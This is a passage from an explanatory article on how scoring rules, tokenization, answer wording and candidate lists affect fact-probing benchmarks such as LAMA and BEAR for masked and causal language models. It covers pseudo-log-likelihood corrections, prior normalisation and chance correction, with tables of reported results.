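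Kauf and Ivanova tested the correction by using BERT to score 782 pairs of short sentences, such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". The tokenizer split about a fifth of the words. Longer sentences should be less probable on average, and they were under GPT-2, a causal model. With the plain formula, BERT gave better scores to sentences with more tokens. The corrected formula reversed this, and its scores also agreed much better with GPT-2's and with how common the words are.

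The correction had a smaller effect on BLiMP, a standard benchmark of 67,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where it raised the accuracy of four BERT-type models by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair are closely matched, so most of the inflation probably cancels out. The choice of formula could matter more in a fact probe, which replaces one name with another that may have a different number of pieces.

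The correction hides later pieces of the same word but leaves later words visible. In "The capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires", the model can use "Aires" to predict "Buenos", which makes the task very easy. Masked models therefore probably still give inflated scores to names of several words, for the same reason that they did to "souvenir".

A more recent method ignores word boundaries. In *Dual-Objective Language Models* (December 2025), Samuel and Charpentier trained models of 470 million weights both to predict the next token and to fill in masks. To score an answer by filling in masks, they masked the token to be predicted and a fixed number of tokens after it, for a total of one to six masks per prediction. With six masks, the model would have to predict "Buenos" without seeing "Aires".

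No single number of masks was best for every test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, going from one mask to six raised one model's score from 18.7 to 26.3 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 29.4 to 34.1 on CommonsenseQA. It lowered the score from 65.2 to 60.3 on BLiMP and from 29.8 to 26.4 on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Samuel and Charpentier suggest that the tests where the score rose have answers with rarer words, which tokenizers are more likely to split.

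They ran every test with one mask and with six and kept the better result, which raised that model's average from 22.6 with one mask to 24.8. This is a reasonable way to find a model's best performance, but choosing the better of two results can never lower a score. Anyone measuring stored facts this way would have to fix the number of masks in advance or choose it on separate data.

Samuel and Charpentier write that scoring with a single mask could underestimate the probability of split words, whereas Kauf and Ivanova measured an overestimate. Kauf and Ivanova are more likely to be right, since seeing the rest of a word nearly always makes the missing piece easier to predict. The disagreement doesn't affect Samuel and Charpentier's results, because they chose the number of masks by accuracy.

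### BEAR's case for the sum

BEAR ranks whole sentences by their sums, with Kauf and Ivanova's correction for masked models. Wiland and colleagues justify scoring the whole sentence with a short derivation. If $t$ is the template with its subject filled in and $a_i$ is a candidate,

$$\log P(a_i \mid t) = \log P(a_i, t) - \log P(t)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so scoring the complete sentences ranks the candidates in the same order as scoring each candidate given the template. In their illustration, "The capital of Uganda is ..." scores −6.2 with Kampala, −7.1 with Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 with Thimphu and −9.8 with Buenos Aires. The longest name comes second, so summing doesn't always put long names last.

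The derivation holds exactly for causal models but is only an analogy for masked models, because a pseudo-log-likelihood is not the logarithm of a real probability. Wiland and colleagues therefore tested scoring only the answer's tokens and found that accuracy dropped significantly. This shortcut would have saved a lot of computing, since a masked model has to run once for every token it scores.

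A likely reason is that the rest of the sentence also contains evidence. When the formula hides "Uganda" in "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", a model that connects the two names will easily predict "Uganda". If the sentence says "Thimphu", the model may predict "Bhutan". The whole-sentence score therefore counts the connection in both directions, while the score of the answer's tokens counts it in one. For a causal model and a template that ends with the answer, the two methods would give the same ranking, because the text before the blank is the same for all candidates. If the template begins with the answer, as in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", a causal model predicts the answer before the subject appears, so only the scores of the later tokens can test its knowledge of the fact.

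Averaging the tokens' log-probabilities tended to give lower accuracy than summing them. Wiland and colleagues explain this with "souvenir" and "gift". The token "so" may have a low log-probability, but "uven" is easier to predict after "so", and "ir" is then close to certain. These easy tokens raise the average for "souvenir", possibly above the log-probability of "gift", which is a single token. Averaging over the whole sentence doesn't prevent this, because any token that is easier to predict than the sentence's average token still raises the mean.

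Accuracy is a fairly good way to compare scoring rules on BEAR because each candidate within a relation is the correct answer about equally often. A rule that favoured names just for being short or long would therefore gain nothing overall. But the comparison only shows that the sum does less harm than the mean, and the sum could still do some harm.

### What splitting a word does to its probability

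The ideal experiment would train two identical models on the same text, with tokenizers that differ only in whether they keep a certain word whole, and compare the probabilities the models give that word. Repeating this for thousands of words would take far too much compute. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the average result from a single model.

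They made use of how tokenizers build their vocabularies. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose, such as 32,000. Running the program past that point also ranks the pieces that just missed the cutoff. A piece just above the cutoff and one just below it should be about equally common and otherwise similar, but the model has learned the first as a single token and the second as two.

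The researchers measured the log-probability that a model gave to the characters of each piece, averaged over the contexts where those characters occur. For pieces that missed the cutoff, they added the log-probabilities of the two parts. Then they fitted a trend through the 5,000 or so pieces around the cutoff and measured the jump at the cutoff. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it to compare, for example, students who narrowly pass or fail an entrance exam.

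In a model with 57 million weights, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside it. This difference of 2.88 means that a string was about 17 times as probable when it was a single token. In a model with 850 million weights, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model would have no gap, because it would give the same text the same probability under any tokenizer. The penalty therefore comes from imperfect learning, not from adding up more negative numbers.

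One possible mechanism, mentioned by Holtzman and colleagues, is that softmax gives too much probability to nonsensical tokens at every step, so a word split into more tokens would lose a little probability more times. Training didn't remove the penalty. In the 57-million-weight model, it dropped early in training and then grew again, even as the model's predictions improved.

A difference of 1 is large enough to change rankings. In the made-up example, the long answer scored −2.4 and lost to an answer that scored −1.5. If being split had lowered its score by 1, it would have scored −1.4 as a single token and won narrowly. This is only an illustration, because the estimate is an average for pieces near the cutoff that split in two, and a foreign city's name may split into more pieces and be much rarer. The models were also small and trained mostly on English. The penalty shrank between 57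 million and 340 million weights but hardly changed between 340 million and 850 million, and this isn't enough evidence to predict its size in a model with many billions of weights.

### DEER's objection to sums

Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, object that BEAR's rule may favour candidates with short names. Their alternative, the DEER probe, doesn't multiply token probabilities.

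DEER asks the model to summarise each candidate in one word, and records the internal vector from which the model would predict that word. It does the same for the incomplete fact, such as (deer, hypernym, ?), after showing the model eight complete ones. (A hypernym is a broader term, so "mammal" would be correct.) It then ranks the candidates by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This assumes that a model that knows the fact would be about to produce a similar word in both cases. Each candidate is represented by a single vector, however many tokens it has, so there are no token scores to add or average.

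DEER is also much faster. BEAR runs the model on every combination of a prompt and a candidate, while DEER runs it once for each prompt and once for each candidate. On a set of relations between English words with 93,003 prompts and about 41,000 candidates, DEER took 16 minutes with the smallest GPT-2, and Jinno and colleagues estimated that BEAR would take 330 days.

To test for length bias, they took 500 of these prompts with 948 candidates and ranked the candidates with OPT-1.3B, a causal model. Under BEAR's rule, correct answers with more tokens tended to rank lower. The paper gives the correlation between length and rank as 0.484 in its text and 0.609 on the corresponding plot. Under DEER, the correlation was 0.005.

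The researchers' conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a question's difficulty is unrelated to the length of its answer. That is doubtful, because long answers tend to be rarer and the model may not know them. DEER's result partly reduces this doubt, because DEER used the same model and prompts, and long answers should have ranked lower there too if they really were harder.

This reply has two problems, both caused by the descriptions that DEER gives the model along with each candidate's name. The description of "deer", for example, includes the fact that the males have solid antlers that they shed. Such descriptions probably help most with rare words, which have long names, so they could hide a real difference in difficulty. They also put information into the prompt that a test of stored knowledge is supposed to find in the weights. Jinno and colleagues acknowledge this, but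 argue that the effect is limited because DEER's rankings agree well with those from LAMA, which provides no descriptions.

DEER's rankings agree well with those from LAMA's method for larger models, but DEER ranks fewer correct answers highly. On facts with single-token answers, where length can't play a role, OPT-6.7B ranked the right answer first for 22% of prompts under LAMA's method and 9% under DEER. The correlation between the two sets of ranks was 0.80 for this model, but only 0.50 for the two smallest models. A method that ranks answers less accurately also tends to have weaker correlations with other variables, including length. DEER was also less accurate in the length test, where OPT-1.3B placed the correct answer in the top ten for 34% of prompts under BEAR's rule and 21% under DEER.

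BEAR's argument and DEER's objection are compatible. Wiland and colleagues argue that the mean gives long answers an undeserved advantage, and their results support this. Jinno and colleagues argue that the sum puts long answers at a disadvantage, which their experiment suggests but can't prove. Lesci and colleagues provide better evidence for that claim by comparing pieces of nearly equal frequency. The sum is the better of the two simple rules, but in causal models it probably still puts long names at some disadvantage.

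Masked models, by contrast, probably still score names of several words too high, because each word of the name helps the model predict the others. This is a particular problem for BEAR, which Wiland and colleagues designed to compare masked and causal models. The comparison is probably most reliable when the candidates are single words of similar length.

### Different wordings of one answer

Some answers score badly because the list of choices uses an unusual name for them. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but if the list has "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" ranks higher, although the model's knowledge of the two countries is the same. They call this surface form competition because the different names for a country compete for the same probability.

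This problem overlaps with the length problem because unusual wordings are often longer, but it doesn't depend on tokenization. Even a perfectly trained model would give "U.S. of A." a low probability, because people seldom write it.

Their correction divides the probability of each answer by its prior probability, meaning its probability after a short neutral prompt $x_0$ that leaves out the question, such as "the answer is:". In logarithms, the score is

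$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_0)$$

This measures how much more probable the question makes the answer. A rare wording is improbable with or without the question, so its rarity largely cancels out.

The correction also removes much of the effect of length. Suppose the three tokens of the long answer, which had −2.0, −0.3 and −0.1 after the question, have −6.0, −0.4 and −0.1 after the neutral prompt. The differences are 4.0, 0.1 and 0, which add up to a corrected score of 4.1. Nearly all of it comes from the first token, because the later tokens are almost fully predictable from the earlier ones after either prompt. If the short answer has −3.0 after the neutral prompt and −1.5 after the question, its corrected score is 1.5, so the long answer scores higher.

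This may also explain why averaging sometimes works. Holtzman and colleagues point out that tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly similar frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer roughly indicates how improbable it is in general. Dividing by length would then be a crude substitute for dividing by the prior.

They tested the scoring rules on GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 16 multiple-choice test sets. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on six of them, in percent. "Prior only" means choosing the answer with the highest prior probability, regardless of the question.

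| Test | Chance | Prior only | Sum | Mean | Divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | about 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (science) | about 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

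On OpenBookQA, changing the scoring rule raises the same model's accuracy from slightly above chance to more than half. Dividing by the prior gave the best result on most of the 16 sets, but not on ARC Easy or HellaSwag. The "prior only" column may explain the difference. On OpenBookQA, the answer with the highest prior is usually wrong, so dividing by the prior helps. On ARC Easy and HellaSwag, that answer is right much more often than chance, so dividing by the prior discards useful information. COPA fits this pattern less well, because dividing by the prior helped there even though the prior alone did slightly better than chance.

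A probe of stored facts should arguably discard that information, because a win based on a candidate's general frequency is weak evidence about the particular fact. But the correction can go too far. Suppose a question raises London's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and a small town's from 0.0001 to 0.001. The town wins because its probability rose tenfold, while London's only tripled. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) object more generally, in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, that an answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low score on each of them.

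### How much the competition matters

Holtzman and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of competing wordings by reversing the COPA questions. The normal version scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". The reversed version puts each cause first and scores the same ending, "the bar closed", after both. Since the scored words are identical, their length and wording can't favour either candidate. In the normal version, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, though both are sensible answers. In the reversed version, the ending had a log-probability of about −12 after either time.

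The researchers concluded that competition was the main reason for the sum's poor results. Their scores support this less clearly than the example does. If competition had lowered the sum's scores, the sum should have done better on the reversed questions. It scored 1 to 4 points higher on them with four of the eight models, no higher with one, and slightly lower with three, including the two largest. The largest GPT-3 model scored 85.2% on the normal questions and 83.6% on the reversed ones. Holtzman and colleagues note that the reversed questions sound less natural, which may have offset some of the gain.

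Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when competition could have changed a model's choice. They subtracted the total probability of the listed candidates from 1, which leaves the probability of everything else, including every alternative wording. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates, even giving all of it to the runner-up would not change the result.

BERT-large's predictions in LAMA illustrate the rule. For the city where Adolphe Adam died, it gave Paris a probability of about 0.6 and London about 0.03. If these were the only two candidates, the remainder would be 0.37, less than the gap of 0.57, so no alternative name for London could have changed the choice. For Conti's birthplace, Rome and Florence had nearly equal probabilities, so even a small probability on another name for Florence could have decided the choice.

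When the prompt listed the choices and included two answered examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of the models trained to follow instructions. But fill-in-the-blank probes usually don't show the model the choices. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the choices received about 0% of the probability when the prompt contained neither the question nor the choices. Showing the choices raised this to 67% on average, while showing the question added only about 3 points. When nearly all the probability goes to strings other than the choices, the rule can't exclude an effect of competition, but there may not have been one, since most of that probability may go to strings that aren't answers.

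Whether to divide by the prior also depends on the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it always improved accuracy when the model couldn't see the choices, as in BEAR, but generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest of their six models, which did best when they could see the choices. Researchers still choose a rule for each test separately. Samuel and Charpentier, following an existing evaluation standard, used the plain sum for BLiMP, the prior correction for three tests including OpenBookQA, and division by the number of characters for the other five. Dividing by characters doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but it still rewards long words whose endings are easy to predict.

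A more direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of each candidate's wordings before ranking the candidates. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that this requires a complete list of wordings, which is rarely available. For facts about people and places, Wikidata's aliases provide at least a partial list.

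## The set of possible answers

A scoring rule gives each candidate a number, but whether the label wins also depends on which candidates take part. If $s(a \mid t)$ is the score of answer $a$ after the prompt $t$, and $O$ is the output space, the model's answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in O} s(a \mid t)$$

One LAMA prompt that Petroni and colleagues print is "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", with the label "Philippines". BERT-large ranked "Manila" first, at −3.2, followed by "Philippines" at −3.6, "February" at −3.7, "December" at −3.8 and "Argentina" at −4.0, so it scored 0 on this prompt. If $O$ had contained only countries, "Philippines" would have ranked first with the same outputs from the model.

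If a model scores each candidate separately, removing wrong answers from $O$ can never turn a correct answer into a mistake, so a shorter list gives the same accuracy or a higher one. The gain depends on which wrong answers are removed as well as on the list's size, meaning the number of answers in $O$. Removing "Manila" corrects the mistake above, while removing "Argentina" has no effect, because "Manila" is a more difficult wrong answer for this prompt. Accuracy also depends on the list's balance, meaning how evenly the correct answers of a relation are spread over it. If half the facts in a relation have the same label, a model that always gives that label scores 50%, regardless of the list's size.

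### From any string to a short list

X-FACTR and KAMEL allow any string as a possible answer, which is the largest set a test can use. LAMA limits answers to the roughly 21,000 tokens that its models share, so every model in a study has the same number of candidate answers. That number can still differ between studies, because the shared vocabulary shrinks whenever researchers add a model with a different tokenizer.

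Most of these 21,000 tokens are the wrong kind of word for any one blank. In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) proposed typed querying, which limits the candidates to the right type. For each relation, the candidates are all the objects that appear in that relation's facts, so the model chooses among cities for a birthplace and among countries for "Paris is the capital of ___".

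One argument against an unrestricted score is that it mixes knowledge with other abilities. After "X was born in", the English BERT tended to predict cities and multilingual BERT tended to predict years. Both fit the sentence, but only cities can match the labels. Grammar can also affect the score. French uses different prepositions in "à Chypre", "au Mexique" and "en Inde", so a single French template is ungrammatical for some countries, and a model may rank a correct answer lower just because it doesn't fit the grammar.

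On answers of several tokens, multilingual BERT's average P@1 over 53 languages was 0.03 without a list of possible answers and 0.17 with one. Better templates helped much less. When a German speaker reworded 18 templates to elicit the right type of answer, the score without a list rose from 19.4% to 20.9%.

How much a model appears to forget can also depend on the set of possible answers. Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024), in *LM-Pub-Quiz*, continued training BERT-base on scientific abstracts and repeatedly tested it on T-REx, both with its whole vocabulary as possible answers and with a closed list for each relation. Its score fell by a much larger proportion in the whole-vocabulary test. By the end, its top three completions of "The native language of Marie Curie is ___" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented", which are common continuations in scientific abstracts.

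Ploner and colleagues conclude that the unrestricted test may not reliably show how much knowledge the weights contain. A closed list is better for this because it can still show whether the model prefers "Polish" to other languages. But someone using the model as a database would have to supply such a list with every query, because the answer would be useless without one.

### What remains when the type is given

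*Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) divides the task into typing (finding the right kind of answer) and ranking (choosing the right one of that kind). When the candidates are limited to the right type, only ranking remains. BERT-base scored 39.6% on T-REx with such lists, which averaged 151 candidates per relation. Petroni and colleagues had measured 31.1% with 21,000 tokens as candidates. The comparison is rough because the procedures also differ in other ways, but it suggests that removing more than 99% of the candidates raises the score by less than nine points, so most of BERT's mistakes were evidently answers of the right type.

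Dufter and colleagues then tried a much simpler program, fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. They ignored the template and chose the candidate whose vector was most similar to the subject's. With a vocabulary of a million tokens, this method scored 41.2%, slightly more than BERT. With BERT's small vocabulary, it scored 26.9%.

The fastText method is never given the relation, but a list of candidates limited to one type supplies part of it. When all the candidates are countries, for example, the one most closely associated with Paris is probably the one whose capital is Paris. A score of about 40% with such a list is therefore weaker evidence of stored facts, because associations between names are enough to reach it.

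Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may answer as fastText does, by looking for similar entities within a type. Equal scores can't establish that, and the two methods gave different answers. BERT used an average of 85 of the 151 candidates, while fastText used 119. BERT's predictions for a relation tended to cluster on one object, often the most common correct answer.

### Balanced and unbalanced answers

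LAMA's frequency baseline shows how far common answers alone can go, because its first choice for a relation is the same for every subject.

| Relations in T-REx | Facts | Most common answer, P@1 (%) | BERT-large, P@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 937 | 1.8 | 74.5 |
| Many subjects share an object | 20,006 | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| All | 34,039 | 22.03 | 32.3 |

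On many-to-many relations, BERT-large scored only 2.3 points higher than a program that ignores the subject, but it scored more than 70 points higher on one-to-one relations, where each subject has a different answer.

BERT-large may have known more than the 10% of facts left after subtracting the baseline's score, because the baseline takes its answers from the test data, which BERT never saw in that form, and the two may be right about different facts. Dufter and colleagues tested the effect of frequent answers more directly by removing every fact whose label was the most common one for its relation. BERT-base's score fell from 39.6% to 35.7%, while fastText's rose to 42.5%. A model that had relied entirely on the most common label would have fallen to zero. BERT's tendency to give frequent answers therefore explains some of its score, but not most of it.

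Individual relations can be much less balanced than the average. Wiland and colleagues found that "Antarctica" is the label for 72% of the facts in T-REx's continent relation, because random sampling from Wikidata had produced many small places near the Antarctic coast, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island. A model that always answered "Antarctica" would therefore get 72% of the facts right, compared with around 15% for guessing a continent at random.

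In BEAR's version of the continent relation, each continent is the correct answer equally often. Ploner and colleagues used this balance to measure three models' preferences, converting the candidates' scores into probabilities and averaging them over all the places. RoBERTa-base (45% accuracy) leaned towards South America and Antarctica, while GPT-2 (62%) and Mistral-7B (98%) leaned towards Europe. On T-REx, RoBERTa's preference for Antarctica would have helped its accuracy.

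### How BEAR builds its lists

Wiland and colleagues started from KAMEL's 234 relations and removed about two thirds of them by hand. They dropped relations whose facts change quickly, such as where a person lives, and relations for which Wikidata often lists only some of the correct answers, such as what an object is made of. They also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, and used GPT-4 to flag candidates of the wrong type, such as "president" in a list of named heads of government.

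BEAR uses a sample of the remaining facts, with the same number for each answer within a relation. WIKI-UNI, an earlier version of LAMA, also balanced its answers this way, but 7 of its 41 relations supply more than half its facts. BEAR has about 150 facts for most relations.

The full collection, BEAR-big, has 78 relations and 40,916 facts. The standard version has 60 relations and 7,731 facts, each with three templates. In 46 of these relations, several subjects share each answer, and the list has 5 to 25 candidates. The other 14 are one-to-one relations with 60 candidates each. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used BEAR to test methods for tracing facts back to training text, and gives the average number of candidates as 31.7.

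The standard version also leaves out people, places and things whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. It therefore tests relatively well-known facts, which a model could have learned from sources other than Wikipedia.

A closed list of candidates reduces the number of true answers that count as mistakes. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 facts from BEAR-big and 100 from T-REx, where the candidates were BERT's whole vocabulary. More than one candidate was correct for 11% of the BEAR-big facts and 35% of the T-REx facts.

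### Results and correction for chance

A model that chose at random would get 4.7% on BEAR. The usual correction assumes that a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses evenly among the candidates for the rest. If $c$ is the accuracy expected by chance, its accuracy will be $k + (1-k)c$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}$$

The result is 0 for random choices and 1 for a perfect score. The table shows this result for nine models. Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models in 2024, and Kissling and colleagues later tested newer ones.

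| Model | Tested by | Accuracy (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | Wiland and colleagues | 66.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Wiland and colleagues | 65.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kissling and colleagues | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-12b | Kissling and colleagues | 53.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Kissling and colleagues | 51.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | Wiland and colleagues | 26.2 | 22.6 |
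| ModernBERT-large | Kissling and colleagues | 22.0 | 18.2 |
| BERT-large (cased) | Wiland and colleagues | 19.9 | 15.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | Wiland and colleagues | 11.4 | 7.0 |

Larger models within a family consistently did better, but newer models did not always beat older ones. The first Gemma-7b got 62.4% in Kissling and colleagues' tests, well above the larger Gemma-3-12b. The Llama-3.1, Gemma-3 and Qwen3.5 models they used had been further trained to follow instructions. That training may change the probability a model assigns to a plain statement without erasing the fact, so the lower scores don't necessarily reflect less factual knowledge. No model in either study has more than 30 billion weights, and much larger models might do better.

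Wiland and colleagues also tested whether BEAR scores depend on the text a model was trained on. BioGPT has the same design as GPT-2 but was trained only on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. Its two versions scored 10.8% and 13.6%, compared with 19.0% for GPT-2 medium and 26.2% for GPT-2 XL. This supports the claim that the probe measures something learned from general text. But both versions of BioGPT scored at least twice as high as chance. Some of this may be knowledge, since biomedical papers do mention countries and universities. Some may come from cues that help a model pick the right answer without having learned the fact. Correcting for chance does not remove either contribution.

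### Why the correction does not make lists comparable

If the assumption behind the correction were right, the corrected score for a given set of facts would be the same with five candidates as with 60. Kissling and colleagues varied the number of candidates on BEAR's one-to-one relations, and GPT-2 large got 49.0% right with five. Wiland and colleagues had measured 20.1% for the same model and relations with all 60. After correction the scores are 36.2% and 18.7%, so the model still appears to know about twice as much with the shorter list.

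A model that partly knows a fact is more likely to get it right when the list of possible answers is shorter. Llama-2-13b ranked Turkey first as the place where Kazım Ayvaz, a Turkish Olympic medallist, died. The correct answer, Sweden, ranked fifth. Suppose the full list has 25 countries, and a researcher shortens it to Sweden and four wrong answers drawn at random. About 46% of the time, the draw will leave out all four countries that ranked above Sweden, and the model will answer correctly. A random guess among the five would be correct 20% of the time.

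Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, looked for a regular pattern in how accuracy falls as a list grows. They tested Laya, a small model that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and found that for $K$ options its accuracy $A_K$ roughly followed

$$\log \frac{A_K}{1 - A_K} = b - m \log(K - 1)$$

where $b$ and $m$ are constants. For pure guessing, $m$ is exactly 1. For Laya, it was between 0.68 and 0.88. A curve fitted to lists of up to six options predicted the accuracy for 7 to 12 options to within 0.6 percentage points on average. On a more mixed set of 35 labels, however, the predictions for longer lists were off by 5 to 11 points.

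The two scores for GPT-2 large would give an $m$ of about 0.5, well outside Laya's range. Two points can't show whether the pattern holds for BEAR, but they suggest that no standard value of $m$ would convert a score on one list into a score on another. Laya is also a different kind of test, because it processes all the options at once, so adding one can change the scores of the others. BEAR scores each sentence separately, so the gap between two candidates stays the same whatever else is on the list.

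The effect of a longer list also depends on how difficult the added answers are. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, varied list length and difficulty separately. Models had to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of 4 to 100 sentences. The study used the same 30 incorrect sentences throughout and drew the correct ones either from an easy pool or from a full pool that included harder sentences. The table gives accuracy corrected for chance, in percent.

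| Model | Easy pool, 4 options | Easy pool, 100 options | Full pool, 4 options | Full pool, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-preview | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 85.6 |
| A.X-4.0 | 96.9 | 95.1 | 85.3 | 56.2 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8 | 71.2 | 74.9 | 13.1 |

Going from 4 to 100 options lowered A.X-4.0's score by less than two points when the added sentences were easy and by 29 points when they came from the full pool. EXAONE scored as well as Gemini with four easy options but 72 points lower with 100 options from the full pool. Correcting for chance barely changes these results.

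These models read the whole list in the prompt, which creates problems that BEAR avoids. With 100 options from the full pool, EXAONE chose one of the first ten positions far more often than the error appeared there. Lee and Son padded shorter lists to check whether long prompts alone caused the decline, and concluded that the main difficulty was comparing so many candidates. The task also tests spelling, so the exact figures don't apply to stored facts, but the interaction between list size and difficulty probably does.

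### Why BERT does worse on BEAR than on LAMA

BERT-large scored 32.3% on T-REx, where it chose among 21,000 tokens, and 19.9% on BEAR, where it chose among at most 60 candidates. Fewer possible answers should make a test easier, so something other than the number of answers must also affect these scores.

Wiland and colleagues ruled out the scoring method as the explanation by using BEAR's rule to rank candidate sentences for the relations that appear in both datasets. BEAR was still harder. BERT-base, for example, named manufacturers very well on T-REx but much less well on BEAR. The gaps between models were also smaller on BEAR, and the researchers suggest this may be because LAMA favours models trained on Wikipedia, such as BERT.

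Some of BEAR's features should make it easier than T-REx, including its well-known subjects and fewer facts with several correct answers. Wiland and colleagues attribute its difficulty mainly to the balanced answers and the removal of names that give away the answer. Their comparison changes both of these and the facts themselves at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributes.

A rough calculation suggests that balance could account for much of the difference. A model that always gives the same answer for a relation gets 22.0% on T-REx, but only about 5% on BEAR. If the correction formula uses 22.0% in place of chance, BERT-large's score on T-REx becomes 13.2%, slightly below its corrected 15.9% on BEAR. This probably overcorrects, because it assumes that BERT gives the most common answer whenever it doesn't know a fact, and Dufter and colleagues' results show that it does so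 less often. Still, the drop from 32.3% on T-REx to 19.9% on BEAR is poor evidence that BERT-large knows fewer of BEAR's facts.

BEAR-big has longer answer lists, with a chance level of 2.5%. BERT-large scored 10.1% on it and Llama-2-13b scored 42.0%. Correcting for chance gives 7.8% and 40.5%, still far below their corrected scores on the standard version. BEAR-big also includes less well-known entities, so the lower scores could come from the longer lists, the rarer facts or both.

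### Hard and random wrong answers

Oji and colleagues kept the facts and the number of candidates the same and changed only the wrong answers. Their dataset, SIFT, has 500 facts in 20 relations. Each fact has five candidates, so chance accuracy is 20%. In the random version, the four wrong answers come at random from the other objects in the same relation. For the hard version, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write plausible wrong answers following rules for each relation, then checked that the answers were false. For example, the wrong answers for a capital include the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours, and those for a person's birthplace are cities in the region that the person's name suggests.

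All the models in the study have 572 million weights. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Training | Language of the test | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| English, then Persian | Persian | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| English | Persian | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Persian | English | 32.8 | 40.0 |

On the English questions, the English model's score fell by 13.6 points when the wrong answers became harder. Its chance-corrected score fell from 61% to 44%. The correction doesn't account for the difference in difficulty because both versions of the test have the same chance level.

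The models in the last two rows had no training in the language of the test, so their scores show how well a model can do by chance. With random wrong answers, the Persian model got 40% of the English sentences right, which under the usual correction would imply that it knew a quarter of the facts in English. Hard wrong answers brought both models closer to 20% but not down to it. With 500 facts, even 26% is too far above 20% to be luck. Oji and colleagues therefore treat these scores, rather than 20%, as the level a model has to beat.

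The choice of wrong answers can reverse a comparison between two groups of facts. Oji and colleagues tested a model in Persian on the facts it had got right in English. Its Persian training text left out every sentence that mentioned a subject in the test. With random wrong answers, the model got 55.2% of the facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world right and 48.7% of the others. With hard wrong answers, it got 25.0% of the Persian-related facts right and 41.5% of the others.

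The likely reason is that a Persian name suggests an Iranian city, which is enough to identify the answer when the other four cities are outside Iran but not when they are all in Iran. The 25.0% is imprecise because the model got only about two dozen of the Persian-related facts right in English under the hard condition. But the English model with no Persian training also did better on the Persian-related facts when the wrong answers were random, by 44.2% to 31.8%, and that lead almost disappeared when they were hard, at 29.2% to 27.4%.

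## Why answer length and the number of possible answers have different effects

Accuracy tends to fall as answers get longer and as the list of candidate answers grows, but for different reasons. An answer's length in tokens depends on the tokenizer, so the same answer can be short for one model and long for another. The test sets the list of candidates, so each added candidate adds one more possible wrong answer for every model.

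Sok and colleagues counted the tokens in the answers to the same 13,635 English questions under three tokenizers. The average answer had 3.21 tokens for Gemma 3, 3.41 for Llama 3 and 3.60 for Qwen 2.5. Gemma's tokenizer encoded 15% of the answers as a single token, and Qwen's encoded 9% that way. The differences were larger in some other languages, such as Russian, where the average answer had 5.45 tokens for Llama and 6.48 for Qwen.

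### A simple model of the two effects

As an illustration, suppose a language model writes its answer freely, and each token has a probability $p$ of being right if the tokens before it were right. The probability of getting all $m$ tokens right is then $p^m$. With a made-up value of $p = 0.8$, the language model gets 80% of one-token answers right and 51% of three-token answers.

Now suppose the test supplies $n$ candidates, and the label independently outscores each of the others with probability $q$. It then ranks first with probability $q^{n-1}$. If $q = 0.99$, accuracy is 97% with 4 candidates and 79% with 25.

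| Length of the label | Writing freely | Ranking 4 candidates | Ranking 25 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 80% | 97% | 79% |
| Three tokens | 51% | 97% | 79% |

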